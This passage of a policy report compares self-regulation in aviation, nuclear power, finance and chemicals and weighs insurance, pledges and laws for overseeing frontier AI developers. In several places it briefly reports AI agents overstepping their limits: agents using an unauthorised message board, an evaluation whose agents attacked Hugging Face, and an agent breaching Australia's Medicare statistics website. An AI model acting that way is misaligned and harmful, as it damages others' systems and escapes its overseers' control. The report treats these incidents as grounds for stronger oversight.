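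Access to models would be harder to arrange than funding. Scientists can buy a car or measure a city's air without the carmaker's consent, but they need a company's consent to study its unreleased model. Companies would have to sign standing agreements to give access to any qualified team the institute sent. These agreements would include a short list of permitted redactions and the team's right to brief public authorities in full. No US regulator can yet require this, and AI companies have less reason than vehicle makers had to pay for research they cannot control.

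The institute would also have to work much faster. The reanalysis of the air pollution studies took about three years, and a developer may replace its model several times in that period. Evaluators would need to be in place before training finished and to publish a short first report within weeks. The review committee could then check the report in detail.

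## How regulators work with industry bodies in aviation, nuclear power and finance

The Health Effects Institute keeps carmakers' funding from influencing its findings, but it only does research. In aviation, nuclear power and finance, companies also help to police one another, backed by a regulator. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws eight lessons from aviation and nuclear power for AI bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum, and argues that voluntary programmes can do important safety work. But it covers only industries where such programmes had already helped, and successes alone can't show which features mattered. The chemical industry is a useful comparison because its programme largely failed.

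### Aviation: learning from near misses

Two US airliners crashed in 1996, killing 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80% within ten years (Matthews 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) formed the same year. Airlines, manufacturers, and pilots' and air traffic controllers' unions sit on it with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines. They decide by consensus, according to a CAST presentation. Unlike CAST, the Frontier Model Forum has no seat for a regulator.

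Much of CAST's evidence comes from a data pool called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), which started in 2007. Airlines submit flight data, which might show that a plane descended too fast, and reports from pilots, mechanics and other staff, which might explain why. MITRE, a non-profit research company, holds the airlines' data with identifying details removed, according to ASIAS. By 2018, the pool included 46 airlines and covered 99% of US commercial airline operations, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018).

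Staff have good reason to report their own mistakes because the FAA and the airline respond with corrective action, such as training, instead of punishment. In 2017 an airline crew landed on a taxiway at an airport without a control tower and reported it. The pilots explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights because a flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights. If they had kept quiet, the next crew might have made the same mistake. The protection does not cover crimes, falsified records or reckless conduct.

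Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Staff reports showed that it sometimes sounded when the aircraft was safe, and that pilots were becoming desensitised to it. ASIAS analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, CAST developed two remedies, and reports of false alarms then fell. Airlines may decline CAST's remedies, but the FAA expects them to assess the risks CAST identifies. If an airline has not done so, inspectors may watch it more closely.

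In 2013 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had limited access to the pooled confidential data. A follow-up review found that the programme still needed work, according to HSToday. An FAA official told The Washington Times (2013) that airlines would not hand over information unless it was kept secret.

The public sees even less, because the FAA keeps airlines' reports about adopting CAST's remedies confidential under its *Commercial Aviation Safety Team Safety Enhancements* (2005). On 28 October 2026 the agency finalised similar protection for the US Aviation Safety Team, a newer body that brings together CAST and its counterparts for helicopters, private aircraft and drones, according to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The FAA argued in its *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) that companies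 would report less if unverified findings might become public. That is a good reason to protect preliminary reports, but a weaker one for hiding which airlines have adopted a known remedy.

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The FAA credits CAST's work together with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to voluntary cooperation. For example, CAST promoted the ground-proximity alarm, but FAA rules also made it compulsory from 2005. Nearly every airline was involved, so there is no comparison group, and fatal crashes are so rare that the rate can change a lot from year to year by chance. The fall in false alarms is better evidence, but only for one remedy.

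### What the Washington collision revealed

On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, concluded that there had been warning signs for years. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) lists several counts of close encounters near the airport.

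| Source | What it counted | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by people | Close calls between airplanes and helicopters | More than 18 a year |
| Cockpit equipment | Alarms telling a pilot to avoid another aircraft | 15 a month |
| Flight tracking | Airplanes and helicopters within 500 feet | 5.6 a month |
| Flight tracking | Airplanes and helicopters within 1,000 feet | 65.6 a month |
| A second tracking system | Airplanes and helicopters within one nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 390 a month |

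The highest count of close encounters is about 250 times the lowest. There was no agreed definition of a close encounter, and the organisations involved had limited awareness of the data. The army's safety system had no record of any near misses there. Bedford told senators in *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator* that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action".

The FAA, which also runs air traffic control, required airlines to have processes for sharing hazard information with outsiders, but its guidance for its own controllers did not require this. The FAA also did not adopt a working group's proposed changes to the helicopter route. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said many people had been afraid to talk to investigators, according to FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame*.

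The NTSB cannot order the FAA to do anything, but it can publish its recommendations and grade the FAA's responses. By September 2026 it had judged 11 of 33 responses unacceptable (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB*). An AI institute without regulatory powers could do something similar if it had the same access to evidence after an accident as the NTSB has by law.

### Nuclear power: peers who can embarrass a chief executive

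The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 threatened every company that ran a reactor. Within nine months, US nuclear companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The standard account, Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end the whole industry.

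INPO sends a team, including experienced staff from other companies, to each plant roughly every two years. The team spends about two weeks watching how people work and looking for bad habits as well as broken rules. INPO then rates the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn at an annual meeting how their plants compare, so a poor rating embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion he or she probably values most.

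INPO's ratings also affect what plants pay for insurance. The reactor owners jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to their plants and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. A plant that neglects maintenance may therefore pay higher premiums before any equipment fails.

But peer pressure was not always enough. INPO's criticism of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had far more force once the regulator had closed the plant. INPO had criticised it for years without getting much change. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the public regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year INPO's president told the owner's board that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

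The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant, so it does not need INPO to tell it what is happening there. It also receives some of INPO's analyses of equipment failures and other events, on condition that it keeps them confidential. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold such reports, reasoning that companies might otherwise stop volunteering information.

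Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. As in aviation, INPO was only one possible cause. Other possible causes were the NRC's tighter rules after Three Mile Island and the high cost of a shutdown to a plant's owner. INPO and the NRC can also miss the same fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining, although both bodies had inspected the plant repeatedly.

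### Finance: an industry body with legal force

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), on which Demis Hassabis modelled his proposal for AI, depends much less on goodwill. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join it. FINRA examines its members, investigates complaints and can fine or expel a firm. It can also bar individuals from working at any member firm.

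The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment and can reject them. A firm that loses a disciplinary case can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA and change its rules. Member firms pay for most of FINRA's work through fees, but people from outside the industry outnumber industry representatives on its board.

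In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would probably succeed in arguing that a private body cannot expel a member without government review. An AI standards body that wanted to keep a dangerous model off the US market might face the same objection, so it would probably need a public agency to confirm its decisions.

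An industry body with legal powers can still exercise poor judgement. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA received several credible warnings about Allen Stanford, who was running a fraud worth billions of dollars. FINRA's own review later found that its staff hesitated partly because they doubted whether they had authority over the certificates he sold. An AI body with a narrow list of risks could miss a serious problem for the same reason.

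### Chemicals: a pledge that members could neglect

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a programme that members had to adopt. Its codes covered pollution, plant safety, transport and relations with nearby communities. For the first decade or so, companies largely assessed their own compliance.

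Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They took the toxic emissions that US plants must report by law, weighted them by how harmful each chemical was, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same business. Members tended to be dirtier than non-members when they joined, and they then improved more slowly. The programme had apparently attracted companies that needed a better reputation, without requiring them to improve in return. The association could expel members for breaking the codes but does not seem to have done so in that period.

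Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, complicate this verdict. One found that members' plants emitted about 16% more toxic air pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, and the other that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by about 69%. This may be because an explosion damages a company's own plant and makes the news, while the harm from emissions falls mainly on other people and is hard to trace. If so, the programme worked where members already had a strong reason to be careful. The association has since added compulsory outside certification.

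### What separates the successes from the failure

Five conditions help explain these results. The table shows how far each industry met them, and it describes Responsible Care as it was in the 1990s.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Finance | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common measure of harm | Good for crashes, poor for near misses | Good, including unplanned shutdowns | Breaches of detailed rules | Public emissions data, which the programme did not use to judge members |
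| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Moderate | Strong after Bhopal |
| Regulator able to step in | FAA can ground an airline | NRC can shut a reactor | SEC can overrule FINRA | Regulators enforced pollution law, not the programme's codes |
| Sanctions | Closer FAA inspection | Poor ratings and higher premiums | Fines and expulsion | Expulsion in theory |
| Protected reporting | Yes, except for serious misconduct | Yes, for ratings and event reports | Limited | Limited |

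Four industries are too few to establish which condition matters most. But the chemical industry had a shared reputation and good public data, and its members still neglected pollution. No one would act against a company that ignored the codes. CAST cannot punish anyone either, but the FAA can put pressure on an airline that ignores a known risk.

Frontier AI has no good common measure of harm. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes that what an AI evaluation should measure is more contested than an airworthiness standard, and that rapid progress keeps changing what needs to be measured. Developers could start with one kind of near miss, such as an agent going beyond its instructions and acting against a computer system, and count cases relative to use. Suppose company A has 20 cases in 10 million agent runs and company B has 5 in 1 million. Company B has fewer cases, but its rate is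 two and a half times as high, so an institute that saw only the case counts would worry about the wrong company.

AI companies share a reputation only to some extent. When INPO began, most US nuclear companies were regional monopolies, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant. AI developers compete directly and may gain customers from a rival's accident. When the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, competitors' products stayed on sale. If officials had instead suspended all models with the same kind of flaw, every developer would have had a reason to help Anthropic fix it, but the suspension would have harmed users much more.

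The US case also shows that a government can intervene without a dedicated AI regulator, although export controls are a crude tool for this. An airline can usually predict how the FAA will respond to a safety problem because rules and past cases guide the agency, but an AI developer has neither to help it predict an improvised order. The EU AI Office, whose powers are set out in law, is closer to the FAA or NRC.

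Sanctions inside the industry are weaker still. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI has announced no enforcement powers. It could copy INPO and rate each company's safety practices in front of all the chief executives, which would need no new law. But a regulator and an insurer backed INPO's ratings, and the executives of competing AI companies may care less about their peers' opinion than nuclear executives did. Visits every two years would also be far too infrequent for an industry that replaces its models every few months.

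Protected reporting is probably the easiest condition for AI companies to copy, with two changes. First, individual workers should be able to file reports, as they can in aviation, because the Frontier Model Forum's exchange is only for companies. An aviation-style programme might have helped the OpenAI staff who saw agents using an unauthorised message board in May 2026 to alert someone outside their team. Second, the programme should protect a person who reports an honest mistake without excusing a company that hides or ignores the problem.

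The second change concerns anonymity, which would protect AI companies less than it protects airlines. If an analyst removes an airline's name from a report, the report could still have come from any of dozens of airlines. The Forum has six companies, so a few technical details would often identify the developer. Legal limits on how an authority may use a report would therefore protect AI companies better than removing their names.

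### Could compulsory insurance supply the pressure?

Insurance might give companies a financial reason to be careful before a regulator exists. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how researchers have looked to nuclear liability law, which often holds a plant's operator responsible for an accident, limits how much it owes, and requires insurance or government backing. In the US, if an accident costs more than the operator's first layer of insurance covers, all reactor owners contribute, with a maximum of more than $150 million per reactor. Each owner therefore has a financial stake in the safety of other companies' plants.

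*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this idea to frontier AI. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research. He argues that lawsuits are a weak deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the developer owns. Insurance can weaken deterrence further, because a company that expects someone else to pay may take less care (moral hazard). Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to prevent losses, for instance by inspecting the company, setting conditions or charging more for riskier behaviour.

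An example shows how much insurance would be needed. Suppose a developer can pay at most $20 billion and has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $200 billion of damage. A precaution that costs $50 million a year would halve that chance. The table assumes that the insurer knows the risk and charges a premium equal to its expected payout.

| | Yearly benefit of the precaution | Worth $50 million? |
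|---|---|---|
| To society | $100 million less expected damage | Yes |
| To an uninsured developer | $10 million less expected loss | No |
| To a developer with $50 billion of cover | Premium falls by $25 million | No |
| To a developer with $150 billion of cover | Premium falls by $75 million | Yes |

With $50 billion of cover, the developer would still skip the precaution, even counting the $10 million it might save on uninsured losses. The US nuclear liability pool is only about $16 billion. If the insurer charged the same premium whatever the developer did, even $150 billion of cover would give the developer no reason to pay for the precaution.

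Trout therefore prefers a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine claims. He wants a single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, and would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurer it owns alone. A single insurer would not have to underprice the risk to compete for customers, a failure he finds in other insurance markets. It would also have a strong reason to fund safety research, because it would pay for an accident at any of the companies.

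The one-in-1,000 estimate is the hardest part. Car insurers can count millions of accidents, but an AI insurer would have no record of catastrophes. It would depend on the same tests that produced three very different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trout discusses this objection and points to insurers that have priced other catastrophic risks, including nuclear accidents and terrorism. However, reactors of the same design stay much the same for decades, unlike AI systems.

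Even a poor estimate of risk might be useful if it gave someone the right to inspect a developer's evidence. An insurer can refuse cover until a developer shows it the training records, tests and incident logs, and a developer that needed cover to operate would find it hard to say no. Neither the British nor the American institute has that leverage. The insurer would probably want to keep what it learned confidential, so the law would have to let a public institute see the evidence too.

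A compulsory insurer owned by the leading AI developers could also shut a smaller rival out of the market in the name of safety, by refusing to cover it or charging it an excessive premium. FINRA's members can appeal to the SEC, and AI developers would need a similar right to appeal to a public authority that could examine the insurer's reasons.

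## What public pledges and laws add to voluntary cooperation

Compulsory insurance would need a law, and most of the leverage that regulators have over airlines, reactors and brokers also needed laws. AI developers have mostly made promises instead, including two large sets in the autumn of 2026. The EU has begun to enforce legal duties, and Australia and several US legislators want to create them.

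Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have broken into someone else's website. If the developer has only promised to behave responsibly, a public institute can remind it of the promise. If the developer has had to publish its safety procedures, the institute can compare them with what happened. A public body with a right to information can demand the logs, and one with a right to test can run the agent itself. If it can also punish the developer for refusing, the developer has more reason to comply with the other demands. The table lists the main instruments in roughly that order.

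| What it mainly gives | Instrument and date | Parties | Main duty | Who checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promise | White House accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | An auditor hired by each company | None announced |
| A promise | Paris call, November 2026 | Six governments, ten companies, four civil society groups | Independent evaluation, published results, incident warnings | Nobody named | None announced |
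| A published document | California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state | State officials | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| A published document | California AB 1405, 2025 text | AI auditors | Join a public state register | A state agency | The public can report an auditor's misconduct |
| A certificate | California SB 813, 2025 text | Developers that volunteer | Meet a state-approved private body's standards | The private body | Loss of the certificate |
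| Information | Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Annual audits from 2028 | Auditors | No audit due before 2028 |
| Information | US FRONTIER Act, a bill of July 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Risk frameworks, audits, incident reports | Verifiers licensed by the government | None yet, as it is not law |
| A right to test | Australian AI Standards, announced November 2026 | Frontier companies operating in Australia | Allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly | A new regulator, advised by the safety institute | "Significant penalties", not yet set |
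| A right to test and to punish | EU AI Act, with fines since August 2026 | Makers of general-purpose models | Supply documents and access; manage serious risks | The EU AI Office | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives all the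 reports.

These layers address a weakness. A separate team responsible for following up on alerts might have stopped OpenAI's evaluation before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But all four layers report inside the company. The wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) gives neither the public nor CAISSI, the US testing centre, a right to see the auditor's findings.

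The accord had no dates until 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies. Reuters reported these milestones from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls.
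- Also by 31 January, each "will aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance.

The order is odd because an auditor hired in December may have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. The reported milestones also include no date for a first audit report, so a company could meet all of them before any outsider had examined a model.

The accord has no announced penalty for missing a milestone. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump called it "morally binding". US consumer law may give it a little more force, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. A developer that advertised an outside audit but never commissioned one would be taking a legal risk. It would be much harder to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's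 word. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, and Duball notes that he left out the FTC.

Pledges also depend on who is president. The companies that made the 2023 White House commitments intended them to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues, according to the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023). No such federal law followed. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their commitments, and only some explicitly said yes, according to its article *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. An institute could not have planned its work around these answers, though silence doesn't prove that a company abandoned its pledge.

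In the 2026 accord, the companies that signed accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. This could help legislators later, because a company that already has an auditor and a board committee will find it harder to argue that a law requiring them is impractical.

### The Paris call

The Paris call for AI safety and security followed on 9 November 2026, after a meeting that French President Emmanuel Macron convened. It covers more than the accord does and includes promises by governments. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate them and build in ways to shut them down. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including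 harm that crosses borders. All participants are to improve early warnings about serious incidents.

For a public institute, the most useful promise is a shared public repository of test results in a standard format. A hospital or a small country's government could use it to compare models without negotiating with each developer. But the repository would hold only "non-sensitive" results, and if companies decided for themselves what was sensitive, they could leave out their worst results. The signatories also want to build on the work of the international network that the institutes already belong to.

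Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list of signatories from the Canadian prime minister's office. The governments are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero.

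The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended the meeting, as did US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* does not list their countries among the signatories. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an initial endorser, which conflicts with the Canadian list. Britain's absence from the signatories is surprising because Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the meeting the AI Security Institute's expertise, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). BetaKit reported in November that the US, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

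OpenAI and Anthropic are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris call. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only the accord, so they have promised audits reported to their own boards, but not the published results or incident warnings in the Paris call. Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have promised those results and warnings but not the audits, because they signed only the Paris call. Neither document would give an institute comparable evidence from all of these companies.

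The French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or sanctions, Libnanews reports. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the contents but that they would never work without regulators to follow up. His objection is weaker in the EU, where signatories that sell general-purpose models already have legal duties.

### What the EU can demand

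The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on makers of new general-purpose models since August 2025. The duties are stricter for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Makers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Makers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

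Enforcement would normally start with a request for documents. If the response is insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model through the interface customers use or by other technical means, and this can include access to source code. If an evaluation raises serious concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market.

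A developer can be fined for refusing access or giving misleading information, as well as for breaking the underlying rules. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide revenue, or €900 million for a developer with revenue of €30 billion. The company can challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice.

Even these powers have gaps. The Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the EU market, so it may not cover an internal research model like the one that did most of the damage to Hugging Face. A company can also avoid the rules by not selling a model in Europe. And although the Office can demand access to a model, it needs skilled people to test it well and tools like the simulated networks that took Britain's institute months to build.

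### American audits and verifiers

US states have taken a less direct approach, with private auditors doing much of the checking. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large frontier developers publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It doesn't require an outside audit. Illinois SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, so any evidence from those audits is more than a year away.

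Two California bills address who should check AI developers' work. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models against standards of their own, and certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give companies a reason to volunteer, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. This would make auditors easier to hold responsible, but it would not require developers to hire one. California's two-year legislative session ended on 31 August 2026, so readers would need to check whether either bill passed, and in what form, before relying on it.

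The federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, combines several of these ideas. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It is a stand-alone version of part of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The FRONTIER Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its requirements increase with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

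The government would license competing verification organisations and could revoke a verifier's licence for poor work. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that has long promoted this model, argues that competition would let methods improve without a new law each time. It also wants the government to have more power to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The design's weak point is that developers are the verifiers' customers. Losing a licence is a serious threat, but the government has to notice bad work first, and when the risk is a rare disaster, it may notice too late.

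As introduced, the bill would also have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Annual audits in Illinois would be an obvious target. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published ten days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law was "more protective". A state that required fewer audits but gave auditors better access might reasonably claim that its law was more protective.

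The bill's prospects are uncertain. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in November, with majorities of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a Trump veto of an AI law would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if everyone voted, so Democrats would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 House Republicans. Trump has opposed federal safety legislation, though his administration asked in March for a light national standard to replace state laws. The revised bill drops much of that replacement, which gives him less reason to sign it.

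The administration has also resisted state laws directly. In February it told a Utah senator that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill on safety plans and incident reports, and the bill then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Another possible federal approach is a role in testing, which Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, included in her October principles (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). That could suit CAISI better than a market of private verifiers, because its own staff would see the models.

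### Australia's plan for two bodies

Australia announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate, less than two months after it revealed that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare statistics website. A review drawing on 64 specialists had already found in 2025 that no Australian regulator was dealing with the risks of general-purpose AI, according to EIN Presswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

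Under Australia's plan, frontier companies would have to secure their models, manage serious risks, publish safety frameworks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly and respond to updated standards. According to a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a new regulator would enforce these duties and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The announcement did not define "frontier company" or "incident", or specify how quickly companies would have to report incidents.

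A parliamentary committee has since proposed some of the missing detail. Its final report recommends evaluators with "employee-like access", clear deadlines for incident reports and more money for the institute, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). None of this was law as of 2 December. The government had earlier hoped to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*.

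Access is the hardest part for a country where most frontier developers do not train their models. The committee suggests that companies training elsewhere could meet the requirement through the international network of institutes. Australia might accept a test by the British or American institute, for example. That institute would still need the company's permission, but the Australian law would give the company another reason to grant it. A developer that refused the British testers might have to satisfy Australia's regulator in some other way or leave the Australian market.

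### Would compulsion make companies say less?

The best argument for legal powers is that a company can't opt out when it expects a bad result. Voluntary access also depends on how willing each company is, as the uneven record on the 2023 White House commitments suggests.

Opponents of compulsion worry that engineers who now speak freely to testers would start answering through lawyers. To address this, Australia's committee recommends "limited-use" protection, under which regulators could not use certain incident reports to penalise the company that made them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on other evidence. The government's announcement did not mention this protection, though the government has accepted a separate recommendation to explore it.

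An example with invented numbers shows why the protection matters. A company discovers a breach that carries a $10 million penalty. If it stays silent, there is a 20% chance that the authorities find out and charge it the $10 million plus a further penalty, *H*, for hiding the breach. The expected cost of silence is 0.2 × (10 + *H*), or 2 + 0.2*H*, in millions of dollars.

| Rule | Expected cost of reporting | Reporting is cheaper if *H* is |
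|---|---|---|
| Regulator can use the report | $10 million | More than $40 million |
| Regulator needs other evidence, and has a 20% chance of finding it | $2 million | Anything above zero |
| Same rule, but the report raises that chance to 60% | $6 million | More than $20 million |

If the law protects reports, a small penalty for concealment may be enough to make honesty the better choice for a company, whereas without protection the penalty must be very large. The last row shows a weakness in the protection, because investigators can use a report to work out where to look even if they can't cite it. The law could also protect evidence that investigators found only because of the report, but a company might then report a breach early to prevent that evidence from being used against it. Protection should therefore not cover reckless conduct or a late report.

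Voluntary cooperation does not remove the fear of punishment either, as the Fable 5 case showed. A company may speak more freely to a regulator whose powers have published limits than to a voluntary partner whose colleagues can improvise penalties.

### Would a law preserve bad tests?

A law that named a particular test would probably be out of date before anyone was prosecuted under it. Suppose that in early 2026 a parliament had banned the release of any model that could complete The Last Ones, a simulated network used by Britain's AISI. By December the test had become too easy for models, but the ban would still have depended on it until parliament amended the law.

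None of the main proposals makes this mistake in its simplest form. The Australian plan makes companies respond to updated standards, and the FRONTIER Act sets a general goal, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", and leaves the method to verifiers. But with wording this general, a developer and a regulator could spend a year in court arguing about what "adequate" means while the model stays on sale.

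The thresholds based on training computation could become just as outdated. A small model distilled from a stronger one may have much of its ability but need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The EU partly avoids this problem because the Commission can adjust its threshold and designate models that fall below it. A US law with a fixed number would need a similar power, preferably held by an agency that has tested some of the models near the threshold.

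### One body or two

The EU AI Office both studies models and gathers evidence that could lead to a fine. An official who notices something alarming in a test therefore doesn't have to persuade another agency to act, and the people who decide whether a company broke the rules can ask the testers what a result means. But a developer's engineers have good reason to be careful with every official from the Office, including one who only wants help improving a test.

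Under Australia's arrangement, the institute's staff could truthfully tell companies that they have no power to fine anyone. That assurance would mean little if staff had to forward everything they heard to the regulator, but without any reports from them, the regulator would have to discover serious dangers on its own. The law therefore needs to define what the institute must report. It could require the institute to report an immediate danger, a concealed incident or a refusal of access, while early findings and technical discussions stayed with the testers.

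Dividing responsibility between two bodies can also fail because of poor communication, as when Australia's safety institute heard late about the Medicare breach. A new regulator would add another place for reports to go. Companies should therefore be able to send a single report that reaches both bodies at once, with legal protections that apply regardless of which body opens it first.

It is too early to say which design works better. The EU's power to impose fines is four months old, and Australia's regulator does not exist. Aviation suggests that people can still speak openly when the roles are combined, provided that the regulator is as specific as the FAA about what it will not punish. The EU AI Office could do something similar by separating the staff who develop tests from those who prepare cases, and by publishing what information the two groups may share. Otherwise, companies will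 probably assume that the groups share everything.

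## How an institute can work with industry bodies and remain independent

Separating a testing institute from a regulator, as Australia plans to do, does not make either of them independent. Both could still rely on the same few companies for models and staff, and both would belong to a government with its own plans for AI. An institute is more likely to lose its independence through a series of arrangements that each look reasonable than through one bad decision.

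### How dependence develops

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often end up shaping the rules meant to restrain them, because each firm has a lot at stake and each member of the public has very little. Suppose an easy safety test saves each of five developers $40 million a year and exposes 300 million people to extra risk valued at $1 per person. The public loses $300 million and the companies gain $200 million. But each company can afford to send engineers and lawyers to every meeting about the test, while nobody will give up a day to save $1. An institute is supposed to represent the public at those meetings, which it can't do well if it fears annoying the companies.

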